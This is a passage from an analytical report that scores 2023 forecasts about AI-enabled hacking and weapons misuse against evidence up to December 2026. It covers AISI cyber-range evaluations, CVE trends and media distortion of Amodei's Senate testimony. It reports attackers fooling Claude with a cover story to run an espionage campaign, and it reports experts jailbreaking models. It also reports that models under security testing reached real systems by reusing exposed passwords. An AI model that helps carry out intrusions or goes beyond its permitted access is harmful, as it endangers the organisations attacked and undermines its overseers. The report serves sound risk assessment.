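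The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Attackers also shifted somewhat from phishing towards work inside networks they had already entered, such as finding out which user accounts existed. Guru and colleagues acknowledged that part of the increase may reflect better detection rather than a change in attackers' behaviour. The second six months ran until March 2026, so the rise does not show exactly what had happened by the end of 2025.

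Anthropic thought the study showed that AI helps less skilled attackers. The least skilled users in the study used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, a small gap. But the researchers had no comparable figures for attackers without AI, and a count of techniques does not show whether any of them worked. The finding is consistent with the UK forecast but is not strong evidence for it.

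The study can't show how common AI is in cyberattacks, because everyone in it was using AI. Anthropic could have found the same 832 accounts, and the same 67.3%, whether there were 2,000 attackers in the world or 200,000. AI might be much more important to hacking in the first case. To measure how common AI is, researchers would need to sample attacks without regard to AI use and count how many involved it.

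The set also leaves out anyone whom Anthropic failed to catch, whose activity it could not describe in detail, or who used another company's model. Mishcon de Reya points out that the most capable attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes attackers who use different models at different stages, so each company sees only part of the operation.

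### How far to trust the companies' accounts

Nearly all this evidence comes from companies that sell AI, and some of them also sell protection against it. Anthropic ended its report on GTG-1002 by advising security teams to experiment with AI for defence. Nobody outside the company can read the conversations it used to make the 80–90% estimate.

*Anthropic's AI Attack Story*, a critical article about the GTG-1002 report, criticises Anthropic for publishing none of the technical traces that security companies usually share, such as the internet addresses and file signatures an attacker used. Other organisations can search their own systems for such traces to protect themselves and test the original claim. The criticism is justified, because although Anthropic notified the authorities and affected organisations, the public could not check its account. The company also corrected its article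 the day after publication. It had written that the attackers made thousands of requests per second, when it meant thousands of requests in total, often several per second. An error that large in a headline claim is a reason to treat the company's other estimates with some caution.

Still, the companies probably did not invent these cases. Anthropic admitted that hackers had fooled its model, Claude, with a simple cover story and that the model's output had then misled the hackers. Neither admission helps Anthropic commercially. The September 2026 report did include technical traces for several of the operations. Two months earlier, Microsoft had independently described one of the Russian group's methods, which targeted people through hotel Wi-Fi. Ukraine's national cyber response team also reported PROMPTSTEAL, under a different name, so that case does not depend on Google alone.

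Press coverage adds much less confirmation than its volume suggests, because many articles can repeat the same source. For example, *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*, a Reuters report, attributed the findings to Anthropic (Vicens and Baptista, 2026).

The companies' judgements about uplift are the least reliable parts of their reports, because the companies have no comparison group. When Anthropic writes that an operation would previously have required a team, it is giving an informed opinion that is not supported by the kind of trial researchers have run in biology.

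### The three forecasts by spring and by the end of 2025

The table lists the main cases by date. Reports usually appear months after the events, so activity from before spring 2025 may have become public only later, or not at all.

| Case | When it happened | Before spring 2025 ended? | Before the end of 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five state groups using AI for routine help | 2023 to early 2024 | Yes | Yes |
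| Chinese campaign against Vietnamese targets | Nine months, reported August 2025 | In part | Yes |
| Ransomware built with Claude | On sale from January 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| North Korean workers relying on Claude | Reported August 2025, start unknown | Unclear | Yes |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Seen in June 2025 | No | Yes |
| Data extortion against at least 17 organisations | Summer 2025 | No | Yes |
| GTG-1002 | Detected September 2025 | No | Yes |
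| Exploit that criminals developed with AI | Reported May 2026 | No | Probably not |
| Russian espionage, ShinyHunters affiliates and the hacktivist | Disrupted December 2025 to August 2026 | No | Mostly not |

The forecast that AI would let less skilled attackers carry out attacks they previously could not was probably right by spring 2025, but the public evidence for that date is thin. It is mainly one ransomware seller with no known victims. By the end of 2025 the forecast had come true. The North Korean workers were deceiving employers in jobs they apparently could not have done without AI, and the seller had spent most of a year marketing ransomware that he or she could not have written without it. Anthropic reported both cases, and both rely on its judgment of what these people could do without Claude.

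The forecast about intrusions was right almost from the start if read literally, as a claim about what was possible. A fairer test is whether AI actually made attackers' intrusions faster, larger and more effective. Nobody had shown this by spring 2025. By the end of the year, the extortion campaign and GTG-1002 had provided good evidence of greater speed and scale. Neither case established that AI made a given attack more likely to succeed, so the claim about effectiveness remains unproven under both readings. The analysts were also wrong to focus on phishing and replicated malware, since the biggest change by late 2025 came from agents running existing tools.

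The forecast about novel malware held up under both readings, if "novel" means malware that works in a new way. In spring 2025 the best counterexample was the ransomware, which did familiar things with new code. By June there was also PROMPTSTEAL, which was new in a more meaningful sense, but it belonged to Russian military intelligence and the forecast was about criminals. Google found one password-stealing program in real use that searched victims' computers with the AI tools installed there. Criminals may well have been behind it, but one program does not make novel malware as common as AI-assisted scams.

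If any newly written malicious code counts as novel, the verdict is less certain. More than two-thirds of the accounts in Anthropic's study used AI to write malware, which gives little reason to think criminals found it difficult. But Guru and colleagues studied only accounts banned for cyber activity, so most ordinary scammers would not appear in their figures, and they did not record how much of the malware was new or how much of it worked. The forecast compared malware with other crimes, and no company has published the figures needed to make that comparison.

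## Automated hacking, software flaws and the amount of harm

In October 2023 the UK government's analysts judged that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025", meaning a 25–35% chance on their scale. They also thought that experiments in finding software flaws and evading detection were far less mature than AI's use for phishing. Researchers can check both statements by giving AI models hacking tasks and counting how many they complete. The harm that followed is much harder to measure, because people who count attacks usually don't know whether the attacker used AI.

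### Two meanings of "fully automate"

On a strict definition of automated hacking, the AI chooses the target, breaks in, decides what to steal and uses what it stole, with no human taking part at any stage. On a looser definition, a person chooses the target and states the goal, and the AI does everything else.

Nothing on the public record up to December 2026 meets the strict definition. Even the criminals who relied most on AI chose their own victims and decided how to profit.

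The closest case to the looser definition by the end of 2025 was GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the tactical work. Anthropic described it as "AI-driven autonomous operations with human supervision" and later wrote that it had run "with little human intervention". But the hackers still approved the main steps, and it is more accurate to count those approvals as human decisions, especially since the hackers had to check Claude's findings first. On that view the UK forecast was right under both definitions, though under the looser one only because the hackers spent a few minutes on each target. Someone who regards the approvals as a formality would say that AI had automated hacking by September 2025.

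### What models could do by the end of 2025

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its hacking tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, a level AISI associates with the first few years of a career. By October 2025, they completed half of them. That year AISI tested the first model to complete any expert-level tasks, a level that usually takes a person more than ten years to reach. The length of the tasks that models could finish without help grew from under ten minutes of expert work in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025.

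These results support a prediction by Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency, who said in April 2023 that within a year AI would not automate all attacks or find every unknown flaw in a piece of software. In early 2024, models still failed almost nine in ten apprentice-level tasks.

Most of the tasks test one skill at a time. To see whether models could combine these skills, AISI built cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. The report gives results for the first three of nine stages in one range. Models increasingly completed the easiest stage, but their success rates on the other two stayed low.

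It may seem odd that models struggled in a simulation while GTG-1002 was breaking into real organisations. The hackers had divided the work into small tasks and corrected the model's mistakes, which AISI's tests did not allow for. They also had about 30 targets. Suppose an agent has only a 10% chance of getting into any one network. If it tries 30, it will get into three on average, and the chance that it gets into at least one is:

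1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

A tool that fails most of the time can still work for an attacker who doesn't care who the victim is, but not for a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry.

AISI may also have underestimated the models. After it spent two weeks improving the software around one model, including the instructions and tools, that model's success rate on a set of practice tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, and criminals can make the same kind of improvement.

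### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

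The network was an easy target because Mythos Preview started with access to it, no security staff were looking for intruders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems without human help, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment.

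A few weeks later, AISI tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but finishing Cooling Tower was new. Developers can therefore change a model's abilities without announcing a new model, and a government that tests only major releases may miss the change.

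The pace of progress had also surprised AISI. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, or about 2.8-fold growth a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. The estimates are rough because only six of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of those.

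Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes some people's argument that Anthropic had exaggerated, since GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on many tests and OpenAI had released it with much less alarm. AISI's scores support the comparison. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. But the similar scores show only that Mythos Preview was not unique, and defenders face a bigger problem when two companies have such a model than when one does.

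### Zero Energy, the test of December 2026

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research, follows many standard security practices and, unlike The Last Ones, contains no weakness that AISI put there on purpose. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that two OpenAI models had got through it without human help in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the details:

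| Model | Successful runs | Median cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row do not prove that the model never fails, since a model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all 12 attempts about 5% of the time. But the improvement since April is clear. The best model then finished a much easier range in three of ten attempts. AISI also reported that both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

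The five hours in the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, refers to the fastest run, which lasted 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9 points out that some coverage compared this time with the five months AISI spent building the range. That comparison does not show how the model compares with a human hacker, because building a test is a different job from passing it.

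Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. AISI accidentally gave the models extra access to internal systems at the start, so they began like an attacker who already had a foothold. The range had automated security controls, but nobody monitored it or responded to attacks. AISI also tested the models without OpenAI's cyber safeguards. The public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter safeguards, and OpenAI vets people who want broader access. Such safeguards slow attackers down, but AISI found in 2025 that experts could often jailbreak models much more easily for other harmful requests than for biological ones.

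Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives another reason for caution. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all its tasks in simulating network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws. But the model scored 52% on tasks about evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, and it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. A model that breaks in well but is mediocre at avoiding detection would do much better in Zero Energy than in a company with an alert security team.

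How a model performs without such a team still matters, because many organisations don't have one. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target "given only a high level desired goal". This is close to the looser definition of full automation. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating, and AISI considers its results consistent with the rating.

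The verdict on automation therefore depends on the definition and on the date:

| How much the person does | By spring 2025 | By the end of 2025 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No known case | No known case | No known case |
| Chooses the target and goal | No known case | Not quite | Yes, in simulations |
| Also approves the main steps | No known case | Yes, GTG-1002 | Yes |

The UK analysts' forecast was right for the period it covered. If they had made the same forecast for 2026, it would probably have been wrong under the looser definition, at least in tests.

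There are also signs that the ability carries over to real systems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that, while undergoing security tests in the summer of 2026, AI models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached real systems. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

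The UK analysts' remark about flaw discovery was accurate for the technology of October 2023. AISI's results from late 2023 show models failing at hacking tasks that a junior employee could do. By 2026, finding flaws was one of AI's strongest skills. AI's ability to evade detection, which the analysts mentioned in the same sentence, has improved less.

When researchers find a flaw in published software, they can have it added to a public list under a CVE number. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), a German article, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed "a majority of what we're seeing" to people using AI to search for flaws.

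The list of CVEs would have grown somewhat even without AI. Zero Day Clock, a public site that tracks software flaws, notes that more organisations are now allowed to issue CVE numbers. Its figures suggest that most of the acceleration is recent. It counted 57,883 entries in the first eight months of 2026, about 7,200 a month. If CVE.ICU's total is comparable, the rate since then has been roughly 16,000 a month. The numbering rules are unlikely to explain such a sudden jump, but nobody has published a breakdown showing how much of it is due to AI.

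Anthropic's own programme, Project Glasswing, accounts for little of the increase. It launched alongside Mythos Preview, costs more than $100 million, and uses the model to help secure critical software. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total.

After a flaw is publicly listed, someone still has to write a repair that breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. Until users do, attackers can exploit the flaw and can use the public entry to find it. In its annual review for 2026, the NCSC warned that even hackers linked to states often exploited flaws for which users had not promptly installed the available repairs.

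### What a steady share of a larger total means

VulnCheck reports that the share of flaws that attackers actually exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. This sounds reassuring, but a steady share of a doubled total is a doubled number:

2025: 48,150 × 1.4% ≈ 670

2026, to 13 November: 100,222 × 1.4% ≈ 1,400

In VulnCheck's figures, the share of flaws that attackers exploit has not fallen. It should have fallen if AI were mostly finding trivial flaws that no attacker would bother with, so attackers appear to be keeping up with the rising number of flaws. The 2026 figure covers only ten and a half months. At the same average rate, the full year would bring about 115,000 entries and 1,600 exploited flaws.

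These figures are estimates, and some evidence suggests they are too high. Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, found 674 new listings in the first eight months of 2026. At that pace there would have been about 880 by mid-November, well short of the estimated 1,400, and some of the listings concern flaws from earlier years. Either exploitation rose steeply in the autumn, or the 1.4% rate does not yet apply to the thousands of flaws published most recently. Zero Day Clock advises against dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number published, because only the latter depends partly on who may issue CVE numbers.

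Flaws found by AI may also be slightly less useful to attackers. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that, for now, AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

On the other hand, the catalogues miss some attacks. In November, researchers published more than 100 flaws in OpenEMR, free software that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use for patient records. VulnCheck set up decoy systems running the software, and the first attacks arrived within 24 hours of the first large batch of CVE numbers. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) counted more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws over 23 days. None of the software's flaws appeared in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. All of the attacks came from 12 internet addresses, so there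 may have been few attackers. Attacks on decoys harm nobody, but the same attackers may well have found real clinics.

The number of exploited flaws is a poor measure of harm, because attackers might use one flaw against a single company and another against 10,000. Many of the AI-assisted break-ins described earlier needed no new flaw because the attacker had a stolen password.

### Did attacks become more common?

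For most of 2026, UK officials said they had not seen a rise in cyberattacks to match the number of software flaws. Martin reported in September that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in the coming months. But Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet observed a corresponding increase in exploitation.

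Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, describes attackers using sets of AI agents originally built for security testing. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October. The agents were fast, cheap and thorough, and often ran on open models. They exploited no new kinds of weakness. They were also noisy enough for defenders to detect easily, which fits Irregular's results on evasion.

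The two statements from November can both be true. Attackers who used to work by hand may have switched to AI, which would increase AI-assisted attacks without increasing attacks overall. The total may also have begun to rise, but officials had not yet confirmed it. To show which happened, the NCSC would have to publish monthly totals for all attacks and for those involving AI.

Broader incident counts also don't isolate the effect of AI. The NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and linked about 75% of them to hostile states, according to Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure*. States attack infrastructure for political and military reasons, and would do so without AI. AI may have let them attack more targets with the same staff, but the count cannot show whether it did.

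Totals for ransomware payments, fraud losses and data breaches have the same weakness. They change with the number of victims who come forward, the price of cryptocurrency and the success of the police against particular gangs. To attribute part of a rise to AI, investigators would need to know which attackers used it and what those attackers would have managed without it. Reports can also agree because they share data. Guru and colleagues gave Verizon some of their results on banned Claude accounts for its 2026 report on data breaches, so a pattern that appears in both counts as one piece of evidence.

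By late 2026, there was good evidence that more attacks involved AI and fairly good evidence that attackers were exploiting more flaws. The public record does not show how much additional money or data victims lost because of AI, and it shows even less about 2025, the year the UK forecasts covered.

### AI in defence

The UK analysts also predicted that generative AI would improve digital defences. This has clearly come true, although most of the public evidence dates from 2026. The large number of newly listed flaws partly reflects defensive work, since many researchers looked for them to get them fixed. Horne noted that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than 1,000 flaws in one month.

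Governments have also used AI to look for flaws in their own systems. A British pilot project, DROMOS, found hundreds of potential security problems in live government networks, some of them critical. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to examine a test version of its own research platform. It found and fixed a mistake in its cloud settings that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The UK has allocated £70 million to a centre that will look for security weaknesses across the economy, and another £60 million to the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents.

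Officials at the NCSC seem to disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Dave Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, argued in September that attackers could use AI more freely and that automated defence was not yet mature enough to rely on. In its annual review, published in November, the agency expected the "structural advantage" to remain with defenders, because they own their systems and can change them. Both may be right, because Chismon was mainly concerned with the near future. An attacker can start using a new model the day it comes out, whereas a hospital may need months to replace old software. The agency also cautioned that defenders will have the advantage only if they invest in it.

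The Zero Energy result makes the near future look more worrying. In its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC told all organisations that their calculation of risk had changed.

### Open models and the commercial frontier

The UK analysts thought it "highly unlikely", a chance of 10–20%, that open-source models would be more capable than the leading commercial ones by 2025. They were right, whether the deadline meant the start or the end of that year. The gap narrowed for a year and a half until January 2025 but never closed. In late 2025, AISI estimated that open models were four months behind on a broad set of tests and eight months behind on longer tasks. In its internal hacking tests that year, AISI found that they were 6 to 10 months behind.

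The length of hacking tasks that models can complete has been doubling every 4.7 months, so a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models means the best commercial models could handle tasks roughly 2.4 to 4.4 times as long. That lead is substantial, but it gives defenders less than a year before anyone can download a model with the same abilities and remove its safeguards. The lag has since shrunk to four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If it stays there, an open model could match the Zero Energy result by the summer of 2027. AISI cautions that earlier gaps do not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps.

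The forecast was therefore correct, but what it described offered less protection than a reader in 2023 might have assumed, because attackers do not need the best model. The agents that the NCSC saw in real attacks in autumn 2026 often ran on cheap open models.

### Were digital risks the greatest?

The UK analysts had ranked digital risks, including fraud and hacking, first for both likelihood and impact up to 2025. They were right about likelihood. By the end of 2025 there were many documented cases of AI-assisted hacking and fraud, while few physical attackers had consulted chatbots, and those who had mostly asked for information they could have found elsewhere.

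Impact is harder to judge, especially compared with that of political manipulation, which the same analysts expected to become just as significant. AISI's research suggests that it had not. In a survey of nearly 2,500 UK voters, 32% of chatbot users had asked AI about election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. But in an AISI experiment, chatbots and ordinary web searches improved the accuracy of people's political beliefs by almost the same amount.

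That experiment tested people who were looking for information, not people a propagandist had chosen to deceive. AISI acknowledges that other studies have found more worrying effects and that models are becoming more persuasive. The analysts' ranking was probably right, but nobody has measured the harm from digital and political misuse on the same scale.

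## How reliable the warnings were as communication

Enough evidence now exists to judge most of the 2023 claims. The table shows which verdicts depend on a definition or a deadline.

| Who | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Joyce | AI would not automate all attacks within a year | Held up |
| Amodei | The models of 2023 were incomplete and unreliable helpers in biology | Held up |
| DHS | AI would strengthen attackers' tactics in the coming year | Held up, if small gains count |
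| DHS | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks on the US would be limited | Held up, though a quiet year proves little |
| UK government | Less skilled attackers would manage attacks previously beyond them | Held up by the end of 2025, and probably by spring |
| UK government | Criminals would have less success with novel malware than with scams | Held up, if "novel" means working in a new way |
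| UK government | AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking | Held up, narrowly on the looser definition |
| UK government | Supply chains would still hinder sophisticated physical attacks | Held up |
| UK government | Open-source models would not overtake the best commercial ones | Held up |
| Joyce | There would be several successful AI-assisted attacks by April 2024 | Partly: attackers used AI, but nobody confirmed the successes |
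| Amodei | Models without guardrails might supply all the missing pieces by July 2026 | Partly: knowledge yes, sound plans and laboratory work no |
| Bengio | AI was likely to lower the barrier to dual-use research | Partly: on screen, but not clearly in the laboratory |
| UK government | AI could make intrusions faster, larger and more effective | Partly: nobody has shown the last |
| UK government | Digital risks would be the likeliest and have the most impact | Partly: nobody has measured the impact |
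| Clifford | People could already get recipes for biological weapons from AI | Did not hold up |
| DHS | Attackers were already using AI to compromise more victims | Did not hold up on the public evidence |
| Amodei | The models of 2023 had some knowledge that Google and textbooks lacked | No verdict possible: the evidence is secret |
| Clifford | The models of mid-2025 could make mass-casualty threats possible | No verdict possible: the wording is too loose |
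| Matheny, Altman, Sunak, the Bletchley Declaration | AI could help people make weapons | No verdict possible: no deadline |

Seven of the nine claims that held up were about what AI could not do or would not do soon, while both claims that failed were about what people were supposedly already doing with AI. Of the seven alarming forecasts with a deadline, two held up, four held up in part and one is too vague to judge.

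Forecasts that something won't happen are more likely to be right over short periods, because most things change little in a year or two. That advantage doesn't last, as the progress in automated hacking during 2026 showed.

### Scoring the UK forecasts

These verdicts don't take account of how confident each forecaster was. The Brier score does. It is the mean, over a set of forecasts, of:

(p − o)²

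Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and they range from 0 for someone who is always certain and right to 1 for someone who is always certain and wrong. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25.

Four of the UK government's main forecasts have both a probability on the yardstick and a reasonably clear outcome. The table uses the midpoint of each range.

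| Event | p | o | (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled attackers manage attacks previously beyond them | 0.975 | 1 | 0.0006 |
| Supply chains still hinder sophisticated physical attacks | 0.975 | 1 | 0.0006 |
| Open-source models overtake the best commercial ones | 0.15 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| AI fully automates hacking | 0.30 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| Mean | | | 0.028 |

The mean score of about 0.03, which looks excellent, depends on two disputable judgements. If the human approvals in the GTG-1002 campaign were only a formality, AI had automated hacking by the end of 2025. The forecast about automated hacking would then score 0.49, and the mean would rise to 0.13.

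The judgement about less skilled attackers matters even more. If one ransomware seller with no known victims is not enough evidence, the forecast had failed at the spring 2025 deadline. Its Brier score then rises from almost zero to 0.95, and the mean rises to 0.27, slightly worse than saying 50% every time. The Brier score is meant to penalise confident misses heavily, because saying "almost certainly" and being wrong badly misleads people.

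Easy questions improve the score too. The UK analysts also wrote that larger and better language models would almost certainly appear, and that open-source models would almost certainly improve. Both happened, and few people in 2023 would have doubted either. Including these two forecasts lowers the mean score from 0.028 to 0.019 (lower is better). The forecast about supply chains was nearly as easy to get right.

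Two successes are also too few to show whether the analysts' "almost certainly" meant a 95–100% chance. If only 80% of the events they described this way happened, they would still have a 64% chance of being right both times. It would take 14 successes in a row to bring the chance of a perfect record below 5%.

Even a forecaster whose probabilities were exactly right would score about 0.10 on average on these four questions, because events with a 30% chance sometimes happen. So a score of 0.03 or 0.13 could easily be luck.

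For comparison, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) gives the scores of ten experienced forecasters hired by Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Their median score on 157 questions was 0.0225, but a minority of bad misses raised the mean to 0.157. The UK analysts' much lower mean doesn't make them better forecasters, because they chose their own questions and, with only four, had far fewer chances of a bad miss.

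Several other UK forecasts gave probabilities for outcomes that nobody can check. For example, the analysts thought it "highly likely" that criminals would adopt generative AI as fast as the general population, but nobody has a reliable survey of criminals. The analysts also wrote that threats they had not anticipated would "almost certainly emerge", so any threat they missed would make the forecast correct. They did not foresee AI agents that run existing hacking tools, and the forecast came true as a result.

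### What made a claim checkable

A deadline made a warning easier to check, but it was not enough on its own. The UK government wrote that "by 2026" synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content". The date is clear, but the government wrote only that this could happen, so the sentence would be correct whether the proportion turned out to be 5% or 50%. The government also did not define "large".

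The analysts applied the same paper's probability scale unevenly when they discussed weapons. They wrote that generative AI "can be used to assemble knowledge" for physical attacks, including biological ones, and that it "has the potential" to help terrorists develop weapons. They gave neither statement a probability, but they gave their reassuring statement about supply chains the highest probability on the scale. A minister who looked only at the probabilities would have learned that an obstacle would almost certainly remain, but not how likely the danger was.

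Amodei's written forecast had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. He gave no number, so it has no Brier score. But researchers could tell from his condition about guardrails which models to test, and he separated what a model could do from what a company would allow. This was more useful than a percentage for anyone designing an experiment, though a percentage would have been more help to a senator deciding how urgently to legislate.

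### From the testimony to the headlines

Amodei included the condition about guardrails in his written testimony but not in his opening statement, and his wording changed again during the hearing. When Senator Blumenthal asked about countermeasures, Amodei described the biological risks as "likely to come in two to three years", according to Hendrix's transcript. On the UK scale, "likely" means 55–75%, whereas a "substantial risk" could be much lower. Near the end of the hearing, he advised senators to prepare for 2025 and 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024". He also restated the condition more loosely, saying that without measures to restrain AI "we're gonna have a really bad time".

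Four news reports show what reached the public. They come from Fox News, The Washington Times (2023), the Indianapolis business newspaper IBJ, and Bloomberg (*Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons*, 2023).

| Version | Deadline | Strength | Condition about guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written testimony | Two to three years | "Substantial risk" | Yes |
| Opening statement | Two to three years | "Substantial risk" | No |
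| Answer to Blumenthal | Two to three years | "Likely" | No |
| Closing advice | 2025 or 2026, perhaps 2024 | "A really bad time" | Yes, loosely |
| Fox News | Two to three years | "Substantial risk" | No |
| The Washington Times | Two to three years | "Substantial risk" | No |
| IBJ | "As little as two years" | "Could" | Only in a separate quotation |
| Bloomberg | None | "Much closer than anticipated" | No |

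Amodei left the condition out of his opening statement, which Fox News quoted accurately and at length, so reporters were not mainly to blame for its absence from the coverage. Including it would have taken about ten more words, and he was the person best placed to keep his forecast from being reported without it.

IBJ changed the meaning most. Later in its article, it said Amodei had predicted that malicious actors could use AI to help develop biological weapons within two or three years, "bypassing tight industry controls". Amodei had described what might happen if nobody put controls in place, not attackers getting around existing ones. He did worry that attackers might steal a model or adapt an open one, but he gave no date for that.

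Bloomberg merged two of Amodei's warnings. It opened by reporting that he had warned that AI would surpass human intelligence, and even help people make weapons of mass destruction, much sooner than expected. Amodei had put biological misuse two to three years away and the dangers of fully autonomous AI further off. During the hearing, Blumenthal similarly suggested that all three witnesses thought superhuman AI was perhaps "just a couple of years away". Yoshua Bengio answered that it could take a few years or a couple of decades.

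The shortened version of the warning is still in use. The forecasting company Mantic later turned it into a question about the end of 2026, *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production*. A dated question is a good way to make a warning checkable, but this one quotes the spoken forecast, which leaves out the condition about guardrails, and its deadline is five months later than Amodei's. A "no" would count against him, but a "yes" based on a model released in autumn 2026 would not show that he had been right about July.

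### Secret evidence

Amodei offered senators a private briefing on his company's biology research. The UK analysts drew partly on intelligence assessments, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also uses classified intelligence in its assessments. The public cannot check any of this material.

The best defence of secrecy is that publication could help an attacker. Researchers may also face legal risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, quoted in Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, warns that people who study how AI could help with weapons, or publish their results, could inadvertently violate national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.

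This is a good reason to withhold details, but not everything. Without revealing any questions, Anthropic could have told the public how many its experts asked and what share the model answered well. The UK AI Security Institute has since published percentages from tests whose riskiest tasks it keeps secret. The "disquiet" of the people Amodei had briefed is weak evidence, because they had all heard the same company describe the same study.

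If a forecast gives a probability, a deadline and a clear outcome, anyone can check it after the deadline, even if the intelligence behind it is still secret. Precision matters even more when a speaker cannot show the evidence, because the speaker's track record is then the public's only way to judge how much to trust the next forecast.

### Company heads with something to gain

At the July hearing, Senator Josh Hawley asked Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic. Amodei did not remember the exact figure but agreed that press reports of a $300 million investment and a stake of at least 10% sounded broadly right (Hendrix). IBJ reported sceptics' argument that exaggerating AI's power could help companies sell it.

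In his written testimony, Amodei anticipated the question of why someone so worried about the technology would build it. He gave three reasons: its benefits could be enormous, giving it up would hand it to adversaries, and the best safety research needs powerful models. All three are also reasons for Anthropic to stay in business, so they do little to settle doubts about his motives.

Amodei's requests are better evidence of his motives. He wanted models to pass rigorous tests before release, and he accepted that this might slow AI development substantially. A delay would cost Anthropic money, though less careful rivals might lose more. He also warned about where the release of large open models was heading. Limits on such releases would mainly have affected Meta, a competitor. But the argument doesn't depend on Amodei's interests, because Bengio, an academic, made it more forcefully, comparing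 the most dangerous open releases to publishing the code for a nuclear bomb.

The verdicts give little sign that commercial interest made the warnings less accurate. The two claims that did not hold up came from a prime minister's adviser and a government department. The sample is far too small to support a general rule. Company heads also have an interest in reassuring people, as Sam Altman did when he defended OpenAI's tools to senators.

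### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose officials warn of a danger, companies add safeguards in response, and nothing happens. That outcome would be consistent with both the officials' claim that the warning worked and the sceptics' claim that the danger was never real.

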